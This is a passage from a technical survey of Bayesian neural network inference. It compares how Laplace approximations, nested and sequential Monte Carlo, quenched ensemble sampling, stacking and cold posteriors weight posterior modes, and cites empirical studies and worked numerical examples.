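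If each member's starting point is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the basins meet at 0.5, with A on the left, about 69% of members land in A. The table shows the effect on a prediction when A's network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and B's gives 0.2.

| Rule for the weights | Weight on A | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Local evidence | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| One member from each mode, weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.55 |
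| Share of training runs | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Peak height alone | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Weighting members by their training loss (the last row) gives a worse answer than weighting them equally, because the loss reflects the height of each mode but not its width.

With ten times as much data, the gap between the log peaks grows to 10 and A holds 99.98% of the posterior, but 69% of runs still land in A, as in Wild and colleagues' example. Correct weights therefore tend to concentrate on one mode as data accumulate. *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling* (Egéa, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example of an exception. If the gap between the total losses stays fixed as the data grow, both modes keep a share of the probability, about 98% and 2% in this example. If the gap grows, even as slowly as the square root of the amount of data, the worse mode's share goes to zero.

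### Errors in many dimensions

Width matters far more in a network than in the one-weight example. If mode B is 1% wider than mode A in each of 10,000 directions, its log evidence gains 10,000 × log 1.01, or about 100. That would outweigh an average loss 0.0019 higher than A's over 50,000 training examples.

Errors in the standard deviations multiply in the same way. If each of a million estimated standard deviations is 0.1% too high, the log evidence is too high by about 1,000. Independent errors of that size in both directions would mostly cancel and leave an error of about 1, and an error that is the same for two modes drops out of the ratio of their weights. But an error of 1 in one mode's log evidence still changes that ratio by a factor of 2.7.

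Systematic errors are also likely. For a million weights, H_k has a trillion entries, so people use simplified versions of it. Keeping only the diagonal, for example, can never make the determinant smaller, so it understates the local evidence, and by more for modes in which the weights are strongly correlated.

Egéa and colleagues prove how accurate a mixture of Gaussians with Laplace weights becomes as the number of observations n grows. They require separate neighbourhoods around the modes, curvature of at least ρ² in every direction, a limit M on how fast the curvature changes near each peak, and tails that fall off quickly. The distance between the mixture and the posterior is then at most

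13 d^{3/2} M / (ρ³ √n)

plus a term that shrinks exponentially in a power of n. The distance is the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and at most √2. With 10,000 weights and M = ρ = 1, the first term falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 170 trillion. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem offers no assurance for a network of that size.

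They also use the mixture as a starting point for exact methods. Importance sampling draws weight settings from the mixture and weights each by its posterior density divided by its density under the mixture. This corrects errors in both the Laplace weights and the Gaussian shapes, as long as the mixture covers every mode. Egéa and colleagues show that the corrections become small as n grows, so the effective sample size is close to the number of draws.

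### Flat directions

The Laplace formula fails if the posterior is flat in some direction, because the determinant of H_k is then zero and the estimated evidence is infinite. Overparameterised networks have many directions in which the likelihood is flat or nearly flat, including those created by the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units.

A weight penalty adds some curvature and makes the estimate finite, but the width in a flat direction then comes from the prior, and the region is often a curved valley that a Gaussian describes badly. The penalty also fails to meet the conditions of Egéa and colleagues, who measure curvature per observation. The prior's contribution to that curvature shrinks as 1/n, so it cannot keep the curvature above a fixed minimum ρ².

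Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the determinant with a different measure of volume. Let θ₀ be a best-fitting weight setting in the region. For large n,

log Z ≈ log p(D | θ₀) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n

The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the required fit improves. Its multiplicity, the integer m, is 1 for an ordinary peak. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2, which agrees with the Laplace formula. Flat directions make λ smaller.

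A model whose output depends only on the product of two weights, a and b, shows the difference. If the correct output is zero and the likelihood relative to its peak is exp(−n a²b²), the best settings form a cross where a = 0 or b = 0. All second derivatives of the likelihood are zero at the centre of the cross. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on each weight and n = 10,000, the evidence is about 0.050 of the peak likelihood. For an ordinary peak, exp(−n(a² + b²)), it is about 0.00008. The theory gives λ = ½ and m = 2 for the cross, and λ = 1 and m = 1 for the ordinary peak.

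This correction matters a lot when comparing modes, because with 50,000 training examples, a difference of 10 in λ changes the log evidence by 108. However, the formula omits a term that stays bounded as n grows but does not vanish. If that term differed by 1 or 2 between modes, the difference would be negligible next to the total log evidence but would still change their relative weights several-fold. The formula can therefore identify the dominant mode when two modes have very different log evidence, but it does not give accurate weights for modes that are nearly tied.

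### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) fit a Gaussian around each member of a deep ensemble and average the results. To reduce computation, they apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer and treat the others as fixed. For five networks on CIFAR-10, fitting the Gaussians took 156 seconds, compared with 6,718 for MultiSWAG. Predictions took only slightly longer than for the plain ensemble. They also applied the method to three-member ensembles on ImageNet.

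They considered weighting the members by marginal likelihood but used equal weights. They argued that all members have the same architecture and hyperparameters, so they are the same model and must have the same marginal likelihood. This is true of the whole model's marginal likelihood, which integrates over every mode, but not of local evidence, which integrates over only one region.

Eschenhagen and colleagues add that the estimated marginal likelihoods varied little between members. But small differences can matter, because a difference of 3 in the log evidence gives one member about 20 times the weight of another. The estimates also leave out each mode's width in all the layers before the last, which contain most of the network's parameters.

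The mixture improved the recognition of unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the probability that the method assigned higher confidence to a familiar image than to a photograph of a house number rose from 95.4% to 96.2%. Since the weights were equal, the added width must account for the gain.

### Bridge sampling

Bridge sampling estimates local evidence from samples instead of from curvature alone. It compares the posterior within one region with a reference distribution g whose total probability is known, such as a Gaussian fitted to the samples from one chain. Write f(θ) for p(D | θ) p(θ) within the region. For any suitable function h,

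Z_k = E_g[ f(θ) h(θ) ] / E_k[ g(θ) h(θ) ]

The numerator is an average over draws from g, and the denominator is an average over draws from the chain. Written as integrals, both averages contain ∫ f g h dθ, and the denominator also contains a factor of 1/Z_k, so their ratio is Z_k. A good h concentrates on the settings that are plausible under both distributions, which form the bridge.

The method corrects a poor Gaussian fit as long as the Gaussian g overlaps the posterior, but this overlap shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Let p be the normalised posterior within the region. A standard measure of overlap is ∫ √(pg) dθ, which equals 1 when the distributions are identical. If the posterior is Gaussian and each standard deviation of g is 10% too large, the overlap is 0.80 with 100 weights, 0.10 with 1,000 and about 10⁻¹⁰ with 10,000. With 10,000 weights, samples from either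 distribution would almost never be plausible under the other.

### Nested sampling

Nested sampling starts from the whole prior instead of from known modes. It turns the integral over all the weights into an integral over one variable, X, the fraction of the prior whose likelihood exceeds a given level:

p(D) = ∫₀¹ L(X) dX

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw N weight settings, called live points, from the prior.
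2. Remove the point with the lowest likelihood and record that likelihood.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior, subject to having a higher likelihood.
4. Repeat. Each replacement shrinks the remaining prior volume by a factor of about e^(−1/N), so the recorded likelihoods and volumes trace out L(X).

As the likelihood level rises, the live points separate into clusters around different modes. Software can follow these clusters and estimate the local evidence of each, so a single run finds the modes and weights them.

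Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied this to a network with two hidden units and nine parameters. The task was a noisy version of exclusive-or, in which the correct class depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. They used 1,000 live points and counted every mode whose local evidence was at least a thousandth of the largest.

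The first run found 14 modes. Most were relabelled copies, since reordering two hidden units and flipping their signs gives 2! × 2² = 8 equivalent settings. A restricted prior, meant to keep one copy of each solution, left two modes and did not visibly change the predictions. Two solutions with eight copies each would make 16 modes, so the first run may have missed or merged some, or some may have fallen below the cutoff.

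The two remaining modes represented different functions. The one with the highest peak fitted the training data best but did worse on new data than the full posterior, while the other did better on new data despite a worse fit to the training data. Ordinary training would favour the first mode, whereas the full posterior combined both in proportion to their local evidence. Weighting the modes correctly can therefore matter even for a tiny network, although this is one example that the researchers designed to have several modes.

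*Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) had already used nested sampling on larger networks, with up to 156 parameters. It trained them on the Boston housing dataset, using zero to four hidden layers and either tanh or ReLU units. It computed the total evidence for each architecture and combined different architectures into ensembles, which improved predictions. Evidence computed from the training data also indicated how well a network would do on new data. Where it did not, the study took the mismatch as a sign that the model needed improvement.

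Yallup and colleagues put the practical limit of nested sampling at around 1,000 parameters. Part of the difficulty is the number of steps. If the posterior is ten times narrower than the prior in each of 1,280 directions, a run with 1,000 live points must replace a point about 2.9 million times. Each replacement is also hard to draw, because the prior's gradient gives little information about where the likelihood is high.

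### Tempering and sequential Monte Carlo

Tempering connects the prior to the posterior through intermediate distributions proportional to p(D | θ)^β p(θ), where β = 0 gives the prior and β = 1 gives the posterior. Low values of β flatten the barriers between modes, so samples can spread out before the modes separate.

Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of weight settings, called particles, along this path.

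1. Draw J particles from the prior and give them equal importance weights.
2. Raise β by a small amount Δ and multiply each particle's importance weight by p(D | θ)^Δ. The weighted average of these factors estimates how much the evidence changes in this step.
3. If a few particles come to dominate, resample the population, so that particles with large weights multiply and others disappear.
4. Move each particle with a few Markov chain steps that leave the current distribution unchanged.
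5. Repeat until β = 1.

The product of the averages from step 2 estimates the total evidence. The weight of the particles near each mode estimates that mode's posterior share, so there is no need to compute local evidence separately.

The usual test in step 3 uses the effective sample size, 1/Σⱼ wⱼ², where the weights wⱼ sum to one. It equals J when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. *Utilising Gradient-Based Proposals Within Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) resamples when this size falls below J/2. It reduces computation by treating only some of a network's parameters as random, while *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) does so by using batches of data. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a parallel version that splits N particles into P separate islands of N/P particles each.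 Each island's evidence estimate can serve as its weight when the islands are combined.

Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, applied sequential Monte Carlo to much larger image classifiers. They used ten particles on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet20 and five on CIFAR-100 for a VGG16, which has well over 10 million weights. When they raised β gradually to 1, the effective sample size fell to 1, which reduced the ensemble to a single network.

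Millard and colleagues kept the particles' weights nearly equal by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of training images, 45,000. A network whose average loss is 0.001 lower then has a likelihood 1.001 times as high, instead of 3.5 × 10^19 times. In this flattened distribution, the whole training set has as much influence as one average image, and they acknowledge that they no longer target the true posterior.

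The particles still predict well, probably because they start from trained networks and move along the gradient of the full posterior. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 91.2% accuracy, against 90.7% for a single network and 93.7% for a five-member deep ensemble. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.0 percentage points, slightly smaller than the ensemble's 5.4. Without the division, accuracy fell to 88.6%. These results support sampling around trained networks, but they provide little evidence about the value of correct weights.

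### When tempering misses a mode

Even with plenty of particles, tempering can miss a mode that is very narrow and very high, because such a mode holds almost no probability until β is close to 1.

If one mode is ten times narrower than another in each of 200 dimensions, its likelihood must be about 9 × 10^200 times as high for it to hold 90% of the posterior. At β = 0.9 this advantage shrinks to about 10^181, while the narrow mode's volume is still smaller by a factor of 10^200. Its share is then roughly 10⁻¹⁹, so a population of 1,000 particles will almost certainly contain none from it, leaving none to multiply when the share becomes large.

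Physicists call such an abrupt change a first-order phase transition. In *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, Yallup (2026) tested tempered sequential Monte Carlo on a target of this kind, in which the narrow mode holds 90% of the probability. The log evidence was about 2.3 too low in 10, 50, 200 and 500 dimensions, as expected if the sampler found only the broad mode, since log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. The effective sample size was large throughout, so it did not reveal the error.

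Yao and colleagues also object that tempering, although it lowers a barrier between modes, does not widen a narrow passage between two regions. They doubt that it will work for large statistical models and report that it failed on a topic model for text.

### Quenched ensemble sampling

Yallup's alternative follows rising likelihood, as nested sampling does, but replaces its hard limit with a gradual one. Let U(θ) = −log p(D | θ). At level E, the particles follow a distribution proportional to

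p(θ) (E − U(θ))²

where U(θ) < E, and zero elsewhere. Nested sampling corresponds to a power of 0 instead of 2. With a power of 2, the density falls smoothly to zero at the edge, and its gradient pushes particles towards higher likelihood. Efficient gradient-based samplers can therefore do the moving.

The algorithm lowers E step by step, reweighting, resampling and moving the particles as in sequential Monte Carlo. Let G(E) be the average of (E − U)² under the prior, counting settings with U > E as zero. The reweighting factors estimate how G changes from one level to the next, and the total evidence is

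p(D) = ½ ∫ G(E) e^(−E) dE

On the target with the narrow mode, the average error in the log evidence was at most 0.22 in up to 500 dimensions.

Yallup then applied the method to networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, which had between 528 and 1,280 parameters. Each run used 1,000 particles. For five classification tasks, he compared the evidence for tanh and ReLU versions of the network. The table gives the log evidence for tanh minus that for ReLU, so a positive number favours tanh.

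| Dataset | Quenched ensemble | Tempered sequential Monte Carlo | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | −6.0 | −6.2 | +2.3 |
| Heart | +7.7 | +7.7 | +19.6 |
| Sonar | +5.3 | +5.2 | +15.7 |
| Australian credit | +10.5 | +10.6 | +36.9 |
| Red wine | −37.3 | −37.9 | +15.9 |

The two samplers agree to within 0.6, while the Laplace approximation is off by 8 to 54 and favours the other activation on two tasks. The Laplace figure describes only one peak, but leaving out relabelled copies of that peak can't explain the error. The tanh network has 2³² times as many copies as the ReLU network because of its sign symmetry. If the copies were separate peaks, counting them would add 22 to every Laplace figure and move all five further from the sampled values.

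Yallup also looked for abrupt transitions in these networks' posteriors and found none, which explains why tempering worked here. Larger networks may behave differently.

A sampler can estimate the evidence accurately and still give the modes the wrong weights. Yallup tested both samplers on a target with two equally probable modes that particles could not cross between. In 200 dimensions, the quenched ensemble put an average of 63% of the probability on one mode, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs. Tempered sequential Monte Carlo averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random resampling lets one mode gain particles while the other loses them. This does not show up in the evidence estimate, which stays the same even if one of two identical modes is lost.

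### How far the methods reach

The table gives the largest network for each method that the studies above applied to networks.

| Method and study | Largest network | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sampling, *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* | 156 parameters | Posterior |
| Tempered sequential Monte Carlo, Yallup | 1,280 parameters | Posterior |
| Quenched ensemble sampling, Yallup | 1,280 parameters | Posterior |
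| Sequential Monte Carlo from trained networks, Millard and colleagues | VGG16, over 10 million weights | Flattened posterior |
| Mixture of Laplace approximations, Eschenhagen and colleagues | ImageNet classifiers, last layer only | Equal by choice |

Methods that estimate each mode's posterior weight extend only to models with around a thousand parameters, and those that handle large networks give the modes equal or nearly equal weights instead.

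It is also unclear how much correct weights would improve predictions. On Yallup's five tasks, the average negative log-likelihood on test data differed by at most 0.002 among the quenched ensemble, tempered sequential Monte Carlo and 1,000 chains of a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The chains had no evidence weights, so either they found the modes in about the right proportions or the modes made similar predictions. The test is not very sensitive, because two of the datasets have only about 20 test examples each. It also did not include a deep ensemble.

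## Choosing weights by predictive performance instead

When chains do not mix, Yao and colleagues weight them by stacking, which chooses the weights that give the best combined prediction on held-out data. Stacking does not estimate posterior weights, and they accept that the result would differ from the posterior even with unlimited data and computing time. In their view, separate modes often mean that no single parameter setting produced the data, and accurate prediction is then a better goal than an exact posterior under the wrong model.

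Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) defend such shortcuts more generally in *Bayesian workflow*. They describe an approximate computation as one that would miss the exact posterior even with infinite computing time, and argue that not fitting a model at all could be worse than using one.

### The stacking procedure

1. Run the sampler many times from widely spread starting points. Each chain should mix within its own region, but the chains need not agree with one another.
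2. If there are many chains, group those that reached the same region.
3. For each chain (or group) k and each training example i, estimate p_k(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ), the density the chain would give to the label yᵢ if that example had been missing from the training data.
4. Find the weights w_k, none negative and with a sum of one, that maximise Σᵢ log Σ_k w_k p_k(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ).
5. Track this score as the number of chains grows. Stop when it levels off, and otherwise run more chains.

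Step 3 seems to require refitting the model once per example. A refit could also end in a different mode, or the modes could merge, and it would then be unclear which refit belonged to which chain. Yao and colleagues instead divide the chain's distribution by p(yᵢ | θ), which removes example i's contribution. For draws θ_s from the chain, the estimate is

p_k(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) ≈ Σ_s r_s p(yᵢ | θ_s) / Σ_s r_s, where r_s = 1/p(yᵢ | θ_s)

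If two draws give yᵢ densities of 0.5 and 0.1, their ratios r_s are 2 and 10. The estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17, whereas the plain average is 0.30. It is lower because it corrects for the chain having already used yᵢ.

A draw that fits yᵢ very badly has a huge ratio and can dominate the sum. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios and replaces them with the values expected under that fit. The shape of the fitted distribution also indicates when the estimate is unreliable.

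This shortcut fails for a deep ensemble because each member is a single point. With one draw, the ratio cancels and the formula returns the member's fit to its own training label. Stacking a deep ensemble therefore requires a separate validation set, which Yao and colleagues also use when they stack point estimates.

Step 4 has no unique answer when different weights give the same predictions. Yao and colleagues break such ties with a weak prior on the weights that slightly favours chains with more effective draws.

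### Duplicate chains

Pseudo-Bayesian model averaging, or pseudo-averaging, also uses the leave-one-out densities, but puts their product in place of local evidence:

w_k ∝ Πᵢ p_k(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

It scores each chain separately, whereas stacking scores the mixture. Suppose there are 100 training examples and two modes, A and B. Each example has a density of 0.4 under the mode that fits it and 0.02 under the other. The table shows the total weight on A.

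| Examples that fit A | Chains in A and B | Equal weights | Pseudo-averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1 and 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 51 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| 51 | 1 and 9 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Duplicate chains distort equal weighting and pseudo-averaging but not stacking, because stacking depends only on the set of distinct predictions. Moving a single example from B to A makes A's product 400 times B's, so pseudo-averaging puts almost all the weight on A. Bayesian model averaging, which weights chains by local evidence, is just as sensitive to small differences in fit and to unmerged duplicates.

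Yao and colleagues saw the effect of weak and duplicate runs when they combined up to 200 runs of variational inference on a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients. Stacking's leave-one-out score was stable after about 10 runs, whereas the scores for equal weighting and pseudo-averaging got worse as the number of runs grew.

### Data with two centres and a model with one

Their clearest example has 100 observations, half from a Cauchy distribution centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The model assumes that all the observations come from a single Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre μ, so no value of μ is right.

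The posterior has two modes, near 9.8 and −9.8. In the simulated dataset, the right-hand mode held all but about a millionth of the posterior probability, so the exact posterior predictive described only half of the data. Stacking gave the right-hand mode a weight of 0.52, close to the true share.

The posterior is so lopsided because it multiplies likelihoods. A typical observation from either group makes that group's peak about 98 times higher relative to the other. With equal groups these factors cancel on average, but chance variation within the groups gives the logarithm of the peaks' height ratio a standard deviation of about 18. In most such datasets, one peak is more than 10,000 times as high as the other.

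Stacking adds up the logarithms of mixture densities instead. Each mode gives a high density to its own group and almost none to the other, so if n_R observations lie on the right and n_L on the left, the score is roughly

n_R log w + n_L log(1 − w) + constant

This is largest when w is the share of observations on the right.

Suppose a share p₀ of the observations, at least one half, comes from a Cauchy distribution centred at a, and the rest from one centred at −a. Yao and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the posterior has two modes if a is greater than 2 and p₀ is below a threshold that depends on a. For an even split, the modes approach ±√(a² − 4), which is ±9.80 when a = 10.

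If p₀ is above one half, the posterior concentrates entirely on the right-hand mode. With an even split and a symmetric prior, the modes are equally good on average, so which one the posterior favours depends on random variation in the data. This variation grows with the square root of the number of observations, so the posterior becomes more lopsided as data accumulate. The favoured mode also never stops switching.

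Stacking keeps both modes, and its weights approach p₀ and 1 − p₀ as the centres move further apart. It also predicts strictly better than the exact posterior. For a = 10 and an even split, the expected log predictive density is −4.83 for the exact posterior, −3.14 for stacking and −3.13 for the true process. Stacking gives a typical new observation about 5.4 times the density that the exact posterior does.

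A more general theorem shows that, for any fixed set of chains and any fixed weights, the leave-one-out score converges to the expected score on new data from the same process as the numbers of examples and draws grow. Stacking should therefore find weights close to the best ones for those chains. It can't supply a mode that no chain reached, or help when the posterior has only one mode. Yao and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of the data centre on 5 and the rest on −5. A model with a single normal distribution then has one posterior mode near 5/3, between the groups, so stacking has no other mode to give weight to.

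Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that combining models can help under misspecification, and the Cauchy example shows precisely how. The benefit is probably smaller for large classifiers, because a flexible network may be able to represent the average of two other networks' predictions with one setting of its weights, whereas no single Cauchy distribution can have two peaks.

### Stacking neural networks

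Yao and colleagues tested stacking on a network with 40 tanh hidden units and about 31,000 weights. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST images to distinguish two digits, and tested it on 2,167. They ran 50 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for 4,000 iterations each and repeated the experiment with three ranges of starting weights.

With starting weights between −50 and 50, the chains differed widely, and the bad ones worsened the predictions of the equally weighted average. Stacking gave the bad chains little weight and predicted better than any single chain. After 1,500 iterations, it already predicted better than the best chain did after 4,000. Bayesian model averaging and pseudo-averaging in effect picked one chain, sometimes the wrong one. With starting weights between −0.001 and 0.001, all 50 chains were essentially identical, and reweighting did not improve predictions.

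The experiment supports stacking as protection against bad starting points. It provides weaker evidence that good networks need unequal stacking weights, since Yao and colleagues found that carefully choosing small starting weights for the network was the most efficient option. The leave-one-out estimates were also unreliable for this network, although stacking still outperformed the other rules.

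Modern image classifiers give even less reason to reweight. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* used validation data to stack ensembles whose members each had a local approximation of the posterior, and the weights came out almost equal. Their normalised entropy, which is 1 for exactly equal weights, was 0.99997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99999 on CIFAR-100. In a 20-member ensemble, 0.99997 means the weights typically differ from 1/20 by about 1% of their value. Noise in a finite validation set would normally push the weights further apart than this, so the optimiser may have barely moved from an equal start. Even so, members with the same architecture and training procedure tend to be about equally good, which leaves little for stacking to improve.

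Unequal weights help more when the members differ in kind. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) stacks networks with different depths and architectures. It first uses a nonlinear measure of similarity to remove redundant members, because penalties on the weights would shrink their influence without removing them. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) notes that stacking often outperforms Bayesian model averaging when no single model clearly dominates, but can perform poorly on small datasets, even with regularisation.

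### Cold posteriors

The strongest evidence from neural networks that the exact posterior may not predict best concerns its width. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

The temperature T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a narrower "cold posterior", as if the dataset contained 1/T copies of every example and the prior were also sharper.

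On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 networks sampled at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained normally. Both accuracy and log-likelihood improved at temperatures below 0.1. The sampled networks still beat the single network at T = 0.0001, which is equivalent to counting each image 10,000 times. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues considered three possible causes: inaccurate sampling, a bad prior and a bad likelihood. Their diagnostics suggested that the sampler was accurate. When they generated synthetic data from the model's own prior, T = 1 was best, as theory predicts for a correctly specified model. These results pointed to misspecification.

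*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), which reports the large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment on CIFAR-10, reached a different conclusion. With the same two architectures, the posterior at T = 1 outperformed ordinary training and a deep ensemble of 50 networks. The study traced the effect to data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and did not find it without augmentation. Altered copies are not independent observations, so the usual likelihood does not describe them correctly.

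Data augmentation is unlikely to fully explain the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work in which the effect persisted even when the model treated augmentation in a principled way. *Priors Matter* (2025) found better performance at lower temperatures in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and suggests misspecified priors as an explanation.

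*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that misspecification causes the cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits the data. It also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different likelihood and prior. For a classifier, raising the class probabilities to the power 1/T makes them no longer sum to one. Dividing them by their sum gives a proper likelihood, and the sum becomes a factor in the prior. With two classes and T = 0.5, that sum is 0.98 if the network is 99% confident and 0.5 if it is undecided, so the implied prior favours networks that are confident on the training inputs.

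Cheng and colleagues tested seven approximation methods with four families of priors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. The results depended heavily on the method and little on the prior family. Cooling clearly helped variational inference with independent Gaussians, possibly because this method can exaggerate the variance of predictions. Temperature had little effect on ensembles with repulsion between weights.

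The stability of these ensembles is weak evidence about the exact posterior, because when members are too far apart to repel one another, temperature mainly changes the size of the training steps. But the results suggest that some reports of cold posteriors reflect the approximation and not the posterior. Cheng and colleagues tuned their methods for accuracy and kept the prior settings fixed, so a more carefully designed prior could still matter.

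Cooling and stacking also correct different errors. Lowering the temperature from 1 to T multiplies every difference in log posterior density by 1/T. If chains could move freely between modes, cooling would make the posterior in the Cauchy example even more lopsided, whereas stacking makes the weights on the modes more even. So the benefits of a cold posterior are not evidence for spreading weight across modes.

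### Prediction and belief

Critics of stacking can object that predictive weights do not express belief about the parameters. In the Cauchy example, the weight of 0.52 estimates how much of the data the mode near μ = 9.8 explains, not the probability that μ is near 9.8, and it would stay near one half after a million observations. Yao and colleagues accept the distinction, but point out that the Bayesian account of uncertainty about parameters is optimal only if the model is true.

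Very different weights can also predict equally well. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict expected annual losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires in US counties, with 20 counties for training and 10 for testing.

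In each task, Bayesian model averaging gave one candidate at least 99.8% of the weight. Stacking spread the weight over two or three candidates, with the largest share between 59% and 76%. On hurricanes, stacking gave essentially no weight to the candidate that had nearly all of it under model averaging, yet the test scores were almost the same, at −5.98 for model averaging and −6.00 for stacking. The scores were equally close on the other tasks. They do not show that more evenly spread weights represent uncertainty more faithfully, and Bhide and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish this.

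The problem is worse for inputs unlike the held-out data. Suppose two modes make identical predictions on every validation example but give "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 on a new kind of input. Every choice of stacking weights has the same validation score, so the combined prediction could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 unless a prior on the stacking weights determines it. Weighting the modes by their local evidence would give a definite answer, though that answer would depend on the prior over network weights.

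Sheinkman and Wade compared the weighting rules on inputs just outside the training range of −1.7 to 1.7. They combined ten runs of variational inference on a network with 20 hidden units. Stacking and equal weights gave very similar predictions, and both improved on a single run. Pseudo-averaging was less accurate and captured none of the uncertainty. When they combined runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead, none of the three rules improved the uncertainty estimates.

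## Ensembles of Markov chains

Markov chains that start at trained networks add the spread around each mode, but they do not correct the modes' relative weights unless they cross between modes.

Suppose mode A holds 80% of the posterior probability and mode B holds 20%, but only 40% of training runs end in A. For a new input, the network at A's peak gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the average over all of A is 0.8. For B, the two figures are 0.2 and 0.3. The table shows the prediction of a large ensemble.

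| Weights on A and B | Peaks only | Average over each mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 (training runs) | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (posterior) | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The correct answer is 0.70, but a deep ensemble gives 0.48 and an ensemble of chains gives 0.50. Running the chains longer would not help, because they already average correctly within each mode. A chain that crossed often between A and B would correct both errors.

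### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues wanted to learn what the posterior of a modern network looks like and were willing to use almost any amount of computation to do so. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* describes their experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB film reviews. They computed every gradient on the full training set and avoided batch normalisation because it makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch.

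One iteration of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has three steps.

1. Draw a random momentum for every weight.
2. Treat the negative log posterior as the height of a landscape, and let the weights move across it like a frictionless particle, in many small steps.
3. Accept the end point or return to the start, with a probability that corrects for the errors of the finite steps.

The particle's travel time was πσ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the prior. If a weight followed only its prior, a particle starting at θ₀ with momentum r would after time t be at θ₀ cos(t/σ) + σr sin(t/σ). At t = πσ/2 the first term vanishes, so the new position does not depend on the old one. This travel time is only a guide for a real posterior, which is not normal.

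On CIFAR-10, a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001 required 70,248 steps per iteration, each with a full pass through the data. Three chains each ran for 290 iterations, the first 50 as warm-up. Producing 720 samples therefore took about 61 million passes, including warm-up.

Izmailov and colleagues checked mixing by computing R-hat for the predicted probabilities on test examples and for the weights. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. R-hat was also low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were in different regions of weight space.

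They then used the samples as a reference for methods that need less computation. The table gives two measures for CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and the reference predict the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The first row compares one chain with the other two combined.

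| Method | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one chain | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussians | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a sampler that adds noise to training steps on small batches. Although a deep ensemble is not a sampling method, it came about as close to the reference as this sampler did. The small gap between the two means little, because the chains themselves differed by 0.074.

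The chains predicted ordinary test images better than a deep ensemble did, but they performed surprisingly badly on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, where deep ensembles were more accurate.

### Whether the chains sampled the posterior

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues reanalysed the CIFAR-10 samples in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022). All three chains gave the same label to 90% of the ordinary test images, but to fewer than 60% of images under some corruptions. To test whether the small number of samples could explain this, they made artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every test set. They concluded that each real chain had explored only part of the posterior predictive, and that further chains would probably find more of it.

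The real and artificial chains labelled the same ambiguous images, so the gap doesn't arise just because a tiny change in probability can flip such an image's label. A better objection is that resampling treats the samples in a chain as independent. Successive samples usually resemble one another, so the artificial chains would agree more than separate runs of a sampler that mixes slowly but properly. Even if this explains the gap, the real chains would have been too short to give reliable predictions on corrupted images.

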